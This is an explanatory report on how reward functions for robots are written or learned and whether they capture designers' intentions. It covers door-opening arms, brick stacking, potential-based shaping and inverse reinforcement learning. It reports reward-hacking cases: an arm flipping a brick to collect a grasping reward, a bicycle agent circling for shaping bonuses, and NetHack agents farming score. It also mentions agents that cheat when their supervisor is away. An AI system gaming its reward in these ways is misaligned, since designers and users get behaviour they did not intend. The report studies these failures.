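# Learned and hand-written rewards in robot learning, and whether they capture what the designer meant

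## Reward functions and what it means for one to match an intention

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. An engineer supplies a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each moment of an attempt, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to make the total as large as it can. Roboticists use the method for walking, grasping and handling objects, where nobody can write down in advance when and how far each motor should turn. The engineer specifies what counts as doing well and leaves the movements to the algorithm. Anything the engineer cares about but leaves out of the reward function has no effect on the training.

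A person can write a reward function by hand, as a formula over sensor measurements, or a program can fit one to data, such as videos of people doing the task. Either way, the robot may end up doing what the function rewards, which may differ from what the person intended. Judging how well a reward function matches an intention requires the field's basic terms and a definition of "match".

### One arm and one door

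In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates*, Gu, Holly and colleagues (2016) trained a seven-joint arm to pull open a real door by hooking its handle. The arm learned from scratch, without human demonstrations. Their set-up has all the parts of a reinforcement learning problem.

The *state* describes the situation at one instant. For this arm it consisted of 21 numbers: the seven joint angles, the rate at which each was changing, the position of the hook, and a four-number orientation reading from a sensor the team had attached to the back of the door. The *action* is what the robot does next, which here was a velocity for each joint, updated 20 times a second. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action. Gu and colleagues used a small neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units each. A *rollout* is one recorded attempt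 at the task. In the door simulation, a rollout ran for 300 steps, or 15 seconds.

At every step the arm received this reward:

r = −c₁ · d(h, e) + c₂ · (dᵢ − d(qₒ, q)) − c₃ · ‖u‖²

Here e is the position of the hook and h is the resting position of the handle, so the first term penalizes the arm for being far from the handle. The orientation reading is q, its value with the door open is qₒ, and dᵢ is the distance between the readings for a closed door and an open one. The second term is therefore zero while the door is shut and grows as the door swings toward its open position. The third term penalizes fast movement, where u stands for the joint velocities. The function d measures distance, and the engineers chose the weights c₁, c₂ and c₃.

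The algorithm tries to make the *discounted return* large. This is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over a whole rollout, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. Gu and colleagues set γ to 0.98. At twenty steps a second, a reward two and a half seconds away then counts about 36% as much as the same reward now. Because both the physics and the policy may involve chance, the usual score for a policy is its expected return, and an optimal policy has the highest possible expected return.

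*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines a Markov decision process as a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next (for a robot, the physics), a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. Given the physics and the discount factor, a reward function ranks every possible policy, or way the robot could behave, from worst to best by expected return. This ranking can be compared with what a person wanted.

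With two arms pooling their experience, training took about two and a half hours, and the final policy opened the door in all 20 trials. During training, the learning curves flattened for a while, with the hook near the handle and the door still shut, until accidental tugs on the handle became frequent enough to learn from. In simulation, the team judged success separately from the reward, by whether the door opened at least 10 degrees in the correct direction. The reward's distance terms were there to guide the search. The team wrote that a simple success-or-failure reward might be much easier to engineer in practice but would make the task substantially harder to learn.

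### The wish, the formula and the behaviour

Presumably the team wanted the arm to open the door every time without damaging the door or the arm, or hurting anyone nearby. The reward formula has no term for a strained hinge or for a person standing behind the door. The engineers addressed some of the missing intention elsewhere in the system by capping each joint's velocity, setting strict limits on joint positions, confining the hand to a sphere, and adding further rules of thumb for tasks that involve contact.

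The *intended reward* is the reward that would rank behaviours as the designer would. Designers rarely write it down, and it may not always exist. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues give a short argument that a suitable reward exists. Take the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as it should, and reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history belongs to that set. If the set is not empty, an optimal policy under this reward behaves well. The argument is correct, but it leaves out the hard part, which is specifying the set. It also covers only the best behaviour and does not rank mediocre ones. Skalse and Abate cite their own earlier work, which gives examples of natural preferences that no reward function can express.

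Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, borrow a distinction from earlier work between what the designers want, the specification they actually build from, and the system's resulting behaviour. A robot can misbehave because the specification doesn't match what the designers want, or because the behaviour doesn't match the specification. An engineer needs to know which has happened, because rewriting the reward fixes only the first problem.

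*Expectation Alignment* (2024) defines a reward as misspecified when the policy that the agent derives from it fails to meet the user's expectations. This can happen even when the agent is able to produce the outcome the user wants, because maximising the stated reward can lead to a different one. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy scores highly on the given reward but fails at the intended task.

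The arm that stopped improving with its hook by the handle and the door shut shows the second fault in its mildest form. The reward formula was sound, because opening the door would have produced a higher reward, but the arm had not yet learned enough to do it. Leike and colleagues use the term "reward-result gap" for a mismatch between the reward and the behaviour that training produces. They list ordinary causes for it, including infrequent rewards, poor exploration and badly chosen training settings.

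A policy can also score highly in training and go wrong afterwards. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an imaginary agent that earns 1 for reaching a door in a maze and 0 otherwise. Every door in training is red, so an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the trained agent might head for either.

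Shah and colleagues observed a simulated agent behaving in an unintended way even though its reward function was correct. The agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, alongside a partner that took the correct route. When the researchers swapped in a partner that took a wrong route, the agent kept following it and accumulating penalties, even though its observations included those penalties. The researchers concede that many of their examples give little information about how often this happens, because they built them to display the effect.

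Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people have in mind for them, and it treats the gap between the designer's intention and the specified objective as a problem in its own right. In an early statement from November 2018, Leike and colleagues asked, "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?" They used the term "design specification problems" for cases in which the agent's incentives differ from the user's objectives, such as when an agent has no incentive to avoid irreversible side effects or gains by cheating when its supervisor is away. A few months later, Hubinger and colleagues introduced the now common name *outer alignment*, which means closing the gap between the training objective and the programmers' intended goal. *Inner alignment* concerns the gap between the training objective and the objective the trained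 system itself pursues. They applied the second term only to systems that run an internal search for high-scoring options, while Shah and colleagues apply it more widely. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes outer alignment as the problem of providing well-specified rewards. For the arm and its door, the question is whether the formula above captures what the designer intended.

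### Copying the actions or learning the reward

Leike and colleagues proposed learning the reward from a user's feedback and then training a policy on that reward. Demonstrations are the other common source, and they can be used in two different ways.

The simpler way uses no reward. In *behavioural cloning*, engineers record what a demonstrator observed and did, then fit a policy that reproduces the action from the observation, much like fitting a classifier to labelled pictures. The data cover only the situations the demonstrator got into. If no demonstrator ever let the handle slip, the recordings don't show what to do when it slips. Cloning also needs actions in a form the robot can execute, such as joint velocities for a mechanical arm, which a phone video of a human hand doesn't contain.

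In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) argue that how well a person controls a robot remotely limits what the robot can achieve by copying demonstrations alone. They trained a humanoid robot in simulation to open doors from camera images. A first policy learned from hand-specified rewards and had access to exact door positions, which only a simulator can provide. A second policy, which had only the camera and the robot's sense of its own joints, learned to imitate the first. The team then trained the second policy further with a reward that depended mainly on whether the robot succeeded, plus small penalties for jerky movement. In this last phase the robot picked up habits it could not have learned by imitation, such as keeping the object it was handling in the camera's view. The first policy had never shown these habits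 because it did not need a camera.

On real doors, the humanoid succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 80% for expert operators steering the same robot through a headset and 60% for novices. It also finished up to 31.7% faster. These figures support the claim about a ceiling on cloning only indirectly, because they compare the robot with the people who would have provided the demonstrations, not with a policy cloned from them.

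A demonstration can also serve as evidence about the goal. A program infers a reward from it, and the robot then learns its own movements by trial and error. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). Leike and colleagues describe the two steps as learning "what" to achieve separately from "how" to achieve it. They see practical gains in this separation, because engineers can examine the reward apart from the policy and use a more capable agent in the same set-up, and the user need not give feedback on everything the agent does. The drawback is that a policy trained on a learned reward, unlike a cloned policy, is not trained to copy the demonstrator. It pursues high reward even in states that no demonstration reached, where the learned reward is little better than a guess.

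### What "unsupervised" leaves for people to do

Some work on learned rewards is called "unsupervised", which in this report means only that nobody labels rewards, goals or steps. For example, *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning* (Sermanet, Xu and Levine, 2016) describes a program that used short videos to infer rewards for opening a door and for pouring a liquid. Nobody scored the frames or marked when the goal was reached, and the program worked out for itself where each step of the task ended and the next began.

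The researchers still chose the task and filmed about a dozen training videos of it with a smartphone from a fixed viewpoint. By grouping eleven clips of pouring, for example, they specified pouring as the task to learn. They also chose how many steps the program should look for, and in the robot experiment they cropped the images to the door.

The program built its reward from visual features, which are measured aspects of each image. These features came from a neural network that other researchers had trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection with human-made category labels. Sermanet and colleagues did not retrain the network, so human labelling done some years earlier for another purpose determined which differences between two images the reward could easily detect. The robot's policy also began from a human demonstration. A person had moved the arm by hand, and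 this demonstration opened the door about one time in ten.

None of this makes the label wrong, but when the designer has labelled nothing, the places to look for their intention are the choice of videos and whatever the older network learned to tell apart.

### Three standards for a learned reward

A learned reward should at least train a particular robot in a particular setting. Engineers can check this by running the training and applying a separate test of success, as Gu and colleagues did with their 10 degrees. A reward can pass such a test and still misdescribe what anyone wanted. The arm's door always stood in the same place, so a reward for bringing the door's outer edge to a certain point in the room would have identified an open door just as well as a reward for the door's angle. Skalse and Abate make this point more generally about imitation, where the inferred preferences need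 not be the demonstrator's true ones as long as they help the robot reproduce the behaviour.

If the door is moved half a metre, the two rewards no longer agree, because the edge of an open door no longer passes through the chosen point. The second standard is therefore that the reward still works when the robot, the scene or the physics changes. Skalse and Abate prove that, under the usual assumptions about how demonstrators act, the ambiguity left in an inferred reward is harmless in the environment where the program learned it, but nobody can guarantee that the reward will transfer robustly to a new one.

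A robot's success under new conditions can show that its policy transfers without showing that its reward does. The humanoid built by Xue and colleagues opened real doors that it had not encountered in training, which is good evidence that the policy transferred. But the rewards were used only in simulation, and those for the first policy depended on handle and hinge readings that an ordinary door does not provide. Testing whether a reward transfers requires training with it again under the new conditions.

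The third standard is that the reward represents what the person wanted. Skalse and Abate consider this crucial whenever the purpose is to understand someone's preferences and motives, which is the purpose of their analysis. It is also the hardest standard to check, because there is no written intended reward to compare with. *Expectation Alignment* proposes checking whether the resulting policy meets the user's expectations. This helps with behaviour that someone has seen, but a reward that passes the check on every door in a building can still be wrong for a door elsewhere.

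A reward that matches the designer's intention does not necessarily work well for training. Rewarding the arm only for opening the door would have come closer to what the team wanted than rewarding it for having its hook near the handle, but the arm would have had much more trouble learning from it. Leike and colleagues suggest that designers may sometimes have to fit a learned reward to the weaknesses of the agent they are training, for example by steering it away from unsafe states, instead of having the reward capture only the user's intentions. A reward adjusted in this way is useful for training but, by design, is an inaccurate record of what the user wanted.

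## Writing a reward by hand

An engineer who writes a reward function has to express what they want the robot to do in quantities that a computer can measure. They usually choose the quantities, find a way to measure them, decide how much reward each one earns, train a policy, watch what it does, then change the formula and repeat the process.

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes writing a reward by hand for a simulated arm with six joints and three fingers. In each rollout, the arm had 7.5 seconds to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another.

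### Choosing the measurements and the amounts

The team had to define "grasped" and "stacked" as numerical tests, which they could write directly because the simulator supplied the exact position and orientation of both bricks. They counted the first brick as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table, since it could only get that high if the arm was holding it. Popov and colleagues note that with a physical robot, locating the bricks may require extra instruments, like the sensor on Gu's door.

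The simplest reward gives 1 whenever the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise. The arm learned nothing from it, because random movements are very unlikely to grasp one brick and set it on the other. The team therefore added smaller rewards for getting part of the way:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fingers close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1.00 |

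They also wrote a smoother version of the reward, which rises from 0 to 0.125 as the fingers approach the first brick, and from 0.25 to 0.5 as the held brick approaches the second.

The team trained ten agents on each of several combinations of reward terms. With rewards only for grasping and stacking, the arm learned to grasp, but very slowly. An extra reward for reaching the brick sped up grasping, but the arm still learned nothing beyond that. It learned the whole task only when the smooth reward terms guided it all the way to the second brick. In a final test from 1,000 random starting positions, the trained policy stacked the bricks 95.5% of the time.

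Popov and colleagues also found a way to keep the simple success-only reward. They started each rollout at a random point along a successful attempt, sometimes with the brick already in the gripper, so that the arm was often close to succeeding. Every agent then learned the task within a million steps, or less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. This method requires successful attempts to start from, which the team took from a policy it had already trained.

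### Three bricks that went wrong, and a humanoid on its hips

The team ran into several failures while designing these rewards. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping led the arm to grip the brick in a way unsuitable for stacking. In another, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because stacking it would have meant losing the grasping reward before earning the stacking reward. In a third, the arm flipped the brick over, which earned the grasping reward because the formula measured the brick's position at the wrong point on the brick.

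The three failures had different causes. The formula did not describe a useful grip. The rewards for grasping and stacking were each reasonable in size, but they were separated in time. The flipped brick came from a measuring error. In each case the arm earned reward without getting closer to stacking the bricks. The problem was visible on video, but a rising score would not have revealed it.

Designers can also express part of their intention outside the reward function, as with the speed and position limits on Gu's arm. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of unexpected behaviour by learning systems, describes a simulated humanoid commonly used as a walking benchmark. The standard set-up ends a rollout when the robot's torso drops below a certain height. Batra and colleagues removed that rule while running an algorithm that searches for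 as many different gaits as possible. The algorithm distinguished gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and the team assumed that a walking robot could not reach zero. The humanoid fell over at once and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground. The height rule was mainly meant to save computing time and make learning steadier, but it was also the only thing that had kept the robot upright.

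### Guiding the learner without changing the goal

Adding rewards to help a robot learn is called *shaping*. Popov and colleagues warn that shaping typically changes which behaviour is optimal. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where they wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, collecting the reward on the half of each lap heading toward the goal.

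Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what kind of bonus avoids this. The engineer first chooses a *potential*, a function Φ that gives a number to every state. It might be higher the closer the robot's hand is to a brick. Each time the robot moves from a state s to a next state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. This is potential-based shaping. Its effect on a whole rollout follows from adding up the extra terms with the usual discounting. For three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, writing Φ₀ for the potential of s₀ and so on, the total is

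(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Over any number of steps, the potential of each state between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel, leaving only the potentials of those two states. If the rollout goes on indefinitely, discounting shrinks the last term to zero. If it ends, the engineer sets the potential of the end state to zero. This leaves −Φ₀, which depends only on where the robot started.

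In a numerical example with γ = 0.9, the potential is 10 when the hand is far from the brick, 20 when near it, 30 when touching it, and 0 once the rollout has ended. One robot goes straight to the brick, while another approaches it and then backs away.

| Step | Straight to the brick | There and back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | far to near: 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8 | far to near: 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8 |
| 2 | near to touching: 0.9 × 30 − 20 = 7 | near to far: 0.9 × 10 − 20 = −11 |
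| 3 | touching to end: 0 − 30 = −30 | far to end: 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Discounted total | 8 + 6.3 − 24.3 = −10 | 8 − 9.9 − 8.1 = −10 |

Both robots end up with −10 from shaping, so any difference between their scores comes from the ordinary reward, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. Shaping still helps the learner, which gets immediate feedback at the second step that moving closer was better than backing away.

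A naive bonus can reward an agent for moving back and forth, because nothing cancels the bonus when the agent retreats. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, gives a small version of the bicycle problem without discounting. Each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move toward the goal. A move forward then earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1. However large the reward at the goal, the agent does better by making another round trip before reaching it. Under potential-based shaping, a move back also loses the 3 that the move forward gained, so the round trip loses 2, as it did without the bonus.

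The 1999 paper also proves that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the reward, can make a worse policy come out best in some environment. An engineer would need to know more about the environment to rule this out. Popov's rewards carry this risk because the arm earned them for as long as it stayed in a situation. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts that practice with rewarding only an improvement in the potential. If the grasping reward had worked that way, an arm holding the brick would have earned nothing more by holding it longer.

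Klassen points out that the ideal potential for each state is the best return achievable from it, which would make learning easy. Anyone who had those returns would already have solved the task, so engineers use estimates. For a grid in which a move succeeds about 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used minus the number of squares left to the goal, divided by 0.8. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that, for several learning algorithms, such shaping produces the same updates as starting the learner with better estimates of what each action is worth. Potential-based shaping therefore acts as a hint about how to reach the goal, and a robot's best behaviour does not reveal whether its reward contained such a hint.

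The guarantee compares the shaped reward with the original one, so shaping also preserves whatever the original formula left out.

### How people actually do it

In his slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox presents a 2023 review of reward functions for self-driving cars, which he published with four colleagues. They looked at 19 papers and worked out the complete reward function for ten of them. Their main test, which requires no training, compares the returns of two drives that everyone would rank the same way. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. If a car earns 1 for each stretch of road and loses 1 for a crash, four good stretches followed by a crash return 3, while staying parked returns 0. The team could apply the test to nine of the published reward functions, and seven of them gave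 the crashing car the higher return.

A formula that passes this test can still encourage risky driving. One published reward for crossing intersections gives 1 for getting across and subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every step. Ignoring the small step penalty, a car that crashes on one attempt in eleven earns the same average reward as a car that never sets off, because ten crossings cancel out one collision. Knox and his colleagues made similar calculations for the published rewards, converted the results into kilometres per collision, and compared them with figures for human drivers.

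Of the 19 papers, 13 used shaping, and the team had full details for eight. None of the eight separated the shaping from the reward for the actual task or used a recognized method of keeping the shaping harmless, and only one acknowledged that shaping might do harm. Knox recommends first writing a reward that measures outcomes and then, if necessary, adding shaping as a separate function. An engineer can then plot both totals and see whether the shaped total is rising while the outcome total falls.

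Designers normally write rewards by trial and error. Researchers behind eight driving papers described their process by email, and all had worked this way. In a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues examined the consequences in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), using a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty. According to Knox's slides, the main finding was that a reward function that gives the best performance in one learning set-up can be a poor choice in another. The set-up includes the algorithm, its settings and the training tasks. An engineer who edits a reward until one algorithm behaves well may therefore have compensated for that algorithm's quirks, and the reward may fail with a different algorithm. One response, *inverse reward design*, treats the written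 reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training setting, without assuming that it holds elsewhere.

These studies concern experts, but Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested people recruited online, most of whom had never taken an AI course. Fifteen of them watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. They specified the behaviour in each video as a goal and as a reward. For the goal, they picked the facts that should be true at the end. For the reward, they filled in a grid of scores for taking particular actions while particular facts were true. A program then computed the best behaviour under those scores and compared it with the video.

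Participants got about 47% of the reward grids right and about 18% of the goals, although the researchers had expected goals to be easier. The most common mistake with goals was to list something that was true during the video but not at the end, such as the robot holding the suitcase when the video ended with the suitcase on the floor. When the researchers changed the videos to show which facts had stopped being true, five new participants got 73% of goals and 67% of rewards right. In another variant with 15 participants, 67% of goals and 67% of rewards were correct. People still preferred goals. In the main study, rewards took them about 1.8 times as long to write, and they rated the work as more demanding.

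These findings are mildly encouraging for reward functions, but Rani and colleagues call them preliminary, and the tasks were very easy. Each task had six or seven facts and four or five actions, and nothing happened by chance. Even so, more than half of the reward grids in the main study were wrong. The definition of "correct" is also generous, because the behaviour in the video only has to be among the best under the specified reward. A reward of zero for everything qualifies, since it makes all behaviour equally good. The researchers call such cases underspecified, and about 9% of the reward grids were correct but underspecified. A correct grid reproduces one behaviour in one known setting, which is the weakest standard a reward can meet.

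### More capable agents

Changing the algorithm or making the agent more capable can expose a fault in a reward. In 2022, Pan and colleagues reported that more capable agents could earn more from a misspecified reward while doing worse by the designer's own measure. This happens because a more capable agent tries more behaviors and finds rewards that a clumsy one may never discover, such as the reward for flipping a brick.

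Later accounts fit this pattern. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2021 competition in the dungeon game NetHack. Winning the game is so rare that agents usually train on the game's score, which goes up when they kill monsters or collect gold. Many of the high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels killing monsters and made no progress toward winning. Dharna and colleagues also argue that large models trained on internet data have not solved the problem and can make it worse. They support this with case studies chosen because the behaviour was surprising, so the collection cannot show how often rewards fail. They advise testing a new objective repeatedly and not trusting it fully even after extensive testing.

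### Letting a language model write the code

Since a hand-specified reward is usually a short program, a language model can write it. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys several such systems. Text2Reward and Language2Rewards turn a task description in ordinary language into executable reward code. The code can use only quantities that the simulator or robot makes available, so these systems need access to data such as object positions. People still design the prompts, templates and list of available measurements.

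Eureka automates the revision as well. A language model writes a reward program, a policy trains on it, and the model rewrites the program using feedback from the training. In ELEMENTAL, published in 2025, a vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, writes code for the features. Inverse reinforcement learning then uses demonstrations to build a reward from those features, which replaces part of the engineer's work.

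Researchers commonly judge these systems by the policies they produce, measuring how often the robot succeeds, how much experience it needs and how steadily it learns. Zhang and colleagues caution that these results depend on how the robot explores, how the policy is built and how the environment behaves, as well as on the reward. Someone also has to define success before a program can measure it, and an omission in that definition will carry over into every revision of the reward. Automation makes trial-and-error design much faster, but presumably carries the same risk of fitting a reward to one training algorithm.

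The generated code can be exact and still miss the task. Zhang and colleagues trace this to cases where the available variables leave out something important. If nothing measures the strain on a hinge, for instance, rewriting the code cannot produce a term that protects it. Code can also miss the task by using the wrong variable. In Popov's flipped brick example, the formula correctly computed the position of the wrong point on the brick, and a language model could make the same mistake.

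### What a written formula is good for

The faults in the driving rewards are embarrassing, but Knox and his colleagues found them with arithmetic, before training a car, because they could read the formulas. An engineer can write down a few rollouts, rank them by preference and check that their returns follow the same order. If they don't, the engineer can see which term is responsible. Popov's team could trace the flipped brick to a specific reference point.

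Corrections of this kind have worked on hard problems. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes how Sony's researchers trained an agent to beat champion players at the racing game Gran Turismo. They first rewarded progress around the track, and the agent learned to stay behind a fast opponent rather than risk a collision. After they added a reward for passing, it learned to overtake. For the strategy game Dota, OpenAI's team combined several signals from the game into one reward, with weights chosen by expert players, and adjusted it only a handful of times. Training was about ten times slower when the reward depended only on winning or losing.

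Games suit hand-written rewards because the computer already keeps track of everything that matters. Even so, AlphaGo's developers, who gave it 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, first needed an exact rule for scoring a finished game of Go, because the rule sets people use disagree in rare cases. Mathewson observes that engineers can program rewards for environments they have built, but that the real world is not programmed. For example, a camera above a real table does not provide a brick's coordinates. Zhang and colleagues list things that people can judge but that are hard to work out from state variables, such as whether a grasp is stable or how much contact is acceptable.

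## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Many people drive well, but few could say exactly how much a safe following distance matters compared with staying in the middle lane. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote that they could drive competently but could not confidently write a reward function for driving well. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers such a reward from demonstrations. It requires a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how the demonstrator's actions follow from the demonstrator's reward.

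Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee across a table. One route passes over an open laptop and the other goes around it. A person guides the arm through the task four times and takes it around the laptop three times. Course slides from the University of Washington (2020) describe a robot learning much the same task, holding a cup upright without moving it above electronics. Its reward used about 95 yes-or-no features, based on properties such as the distance to each object and whether the object was electronic.

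### Treating every choice as the best one

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) formally sets out the problem of inferring a reward from demonstrations. It uses the simplest behavioural model available, which assumes that the demonstrator's policy is optimal. The task is then to find the rewards that make that policy optimal.

Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of slides for a robot-learning course, derives the condition in a few lines. Suppose the reward depends only on the current state, and label the demonstrator's choice in every state "action 1". The robot collects the current state's reward whatever it does next, so its actions differ only in where they lead. Action 1 is optimal if the states it leads to have at least as high an expected return as the states that any other action leads to. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the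 resulting formula, which must hold in every state and for every other action a:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for each state. P₁ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action 1, and Pₐ is the same table for action a. I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the discounted return from each state for a robot that keeps doing what the demonstrator did.

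For a demonstrator who always goes around the laptop, the formula requires only that going around earn at least as much as passing over it. Rewards of 5 for going around and 2 for passing over satisfy this, but so do 1 and 0.99, or 0 and 0. Ng and Russell therefore added two criteria for choosing among the solutions. They preferred rewards that put the widest gap between the demonstrated action and the next best one, and they capped the size of each reward. They also subtracted a penalty proportional to the total size of the rewards, which favours solutions with rewards in only a few states. Linear programming, a standard method, then finds the best solution efficiently.

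These criteria give a definite answer, but they come from the programmer, not the demonstrations. With rewards limited to between −1 and 1, maximizing the gap between them assigns 1 to going around the laptop and −1 to passing over it, however much or little the demonstrator cares about the laptop. A penalty weight below 1 leaves these rewards unchanged, and a weight above 1 makes both zero.

The person in the example also went over the laptop once. If every demonstrated choice has to be optimal, both routes must have the same return, so the inferred reward does not reflect the three-to-one preference.

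### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng did not require the demonstrator to be optimal. They assumed that the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of known features, w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of a state and w lists their weights. The expected return of a policy π is then w · μ(π), where

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

is the expected discounted total of each feature. Two policies with the same totals have the same return, whatever the weights are. A robot that matches the demonstrator's totals therefore does as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own reward, even if nobody ever finds out what that reward is.

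The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the reward weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, then trains a new policy on the reward those weights define. It stops when the widest margin is no more than a small threshold ε.

In the laptop example, let the only feature be 1 for passing over the laptop and 0 for going around, so the demonstrator's average is 0.25. If the first policy always passes over, its total is 1. A weight of −1 gives the demonstrator −0.25 and this policy −1, a margin of 0.75. Training on that weight produces a policy that always goes around, with a total of 0. Now no weight gives the demonstrator a higher reward than both policies, because the second policy scores higher than the demonstrator under any negative weight, and the first does under any positive weight. The program stops because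 the widest margin it can reach is zero, with a weight of zero.

The final reward is thus zero everywhere, so it doesn't describe anyone's preferences. The robot can match the demonstrator's total of 0.25 by choosing between the two policies at random before each rollout, passing over the laptop one time in four. Alternatively, Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer examine the policies and pick an acceptable one. A designer who owned the laptop would presumably pick the policy that always goes around it, but that choice would come from the designer's judgement, not the learned reward.

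Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee concerns performance and that the algorithm may not recover the true reward. They also show that the number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states. If the features leave out part of the true reward, the robot's possible shortfall in performance grows with the size of that part. If the laptop had not been included as a feature, the program might not have been able to distinguish the two routes.

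### Giving each route a probability

Many different policies can match the same feature totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose among them with the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most evenly spread probabilities that still match the totals. This avoids adding any preference that the totals do not require. When the same action always has the same result, the probability of a path ζ is

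P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z

Here f(ζ) lists the feature totals along the path, θ lists the weights, and θ · f(ζ) is the path's reward. The *normalising constant* Z is the sum of exp(θ · f) over every possible path, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path becomes exponentially less likely as its reward falls. The model therefore allows for occasional poor choices, although real people can also behave in ways it does not describe.

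With two routes, the calculation fits on one line. The demonstrator went around three times as often as over, so

exp(r_around) / exp(r_over) = 3, and r_around − r_over = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

The trials determine the difference between the rewards but not their level. Rewards of 1.10 and 0 fit the trials, and so do 101.10 and 100, because adding the same amount to both rewards multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, which leaves the fraction unchanged.

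With more routes and features, a program finds the weights by repeated adjustment. Ziebart and colleagues showed that the direction of each adjustment, the gradient, is the demonstrated feature totals minus the totals the current weights predict. In the laptop example, if θ is the weight on passing over, a program that starts at zero and moves by four times the gradient goes through these steps:

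| Weight θ | Predicted share over the laptop | Demonstrated minus predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.250 |
| −1.000 | 0.269 | −0.019 |
| −1.076 | 0.254 | −0.004 |
| −1.093 | 0.251 | −0.001 |

The weight settles at −1.10. This figure rests on only four choices, and someone choosing by coin toss would go around at least three times out of four about 31% of the time. If the person had gone around every time, no finite weight would have fitted best, and the program would have kept lowering the weight until a penalty on large weights stopped it.

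Ziebart and colleagues assigned probabilities to whole paths rather than to individual actions. They explain why with an example of three equally good routes between two places. If two of the routes share their first stretch of road, a model that chooses action by action gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each. The percentages can change on the return trip, although the routes are the same. A model of whole paths gives each route a probability of one third in both directions.

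They tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Their map had over 300,000 road segments, and 22 features described each route by its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. On 7,403 trips that the program had not trained on, the route it rated most likely between the start and end shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for the route with the shortest expected travel time. The improvement is modest, but engineers can read and question the learned weights. For example, the program expressed the penalty for each kind of turn and road in seconds, and added 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which discourages routes made of many short roads. Predicting the routes well does not establish that the drivers chose them for the reasons the weights describe.

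### Too many movements to add up

Computing Z for two routes means adding two numbers, but a robot arm can move in many more ways. An arm like Gu's has seven joints and receives 20 commands a second. Even if each joint could only move forward, move back or stay still, there would be 3⁷ = 2,187 possible commands at each step and about 10³³⁴ sequences of commands to sum over for five seconds of movement.

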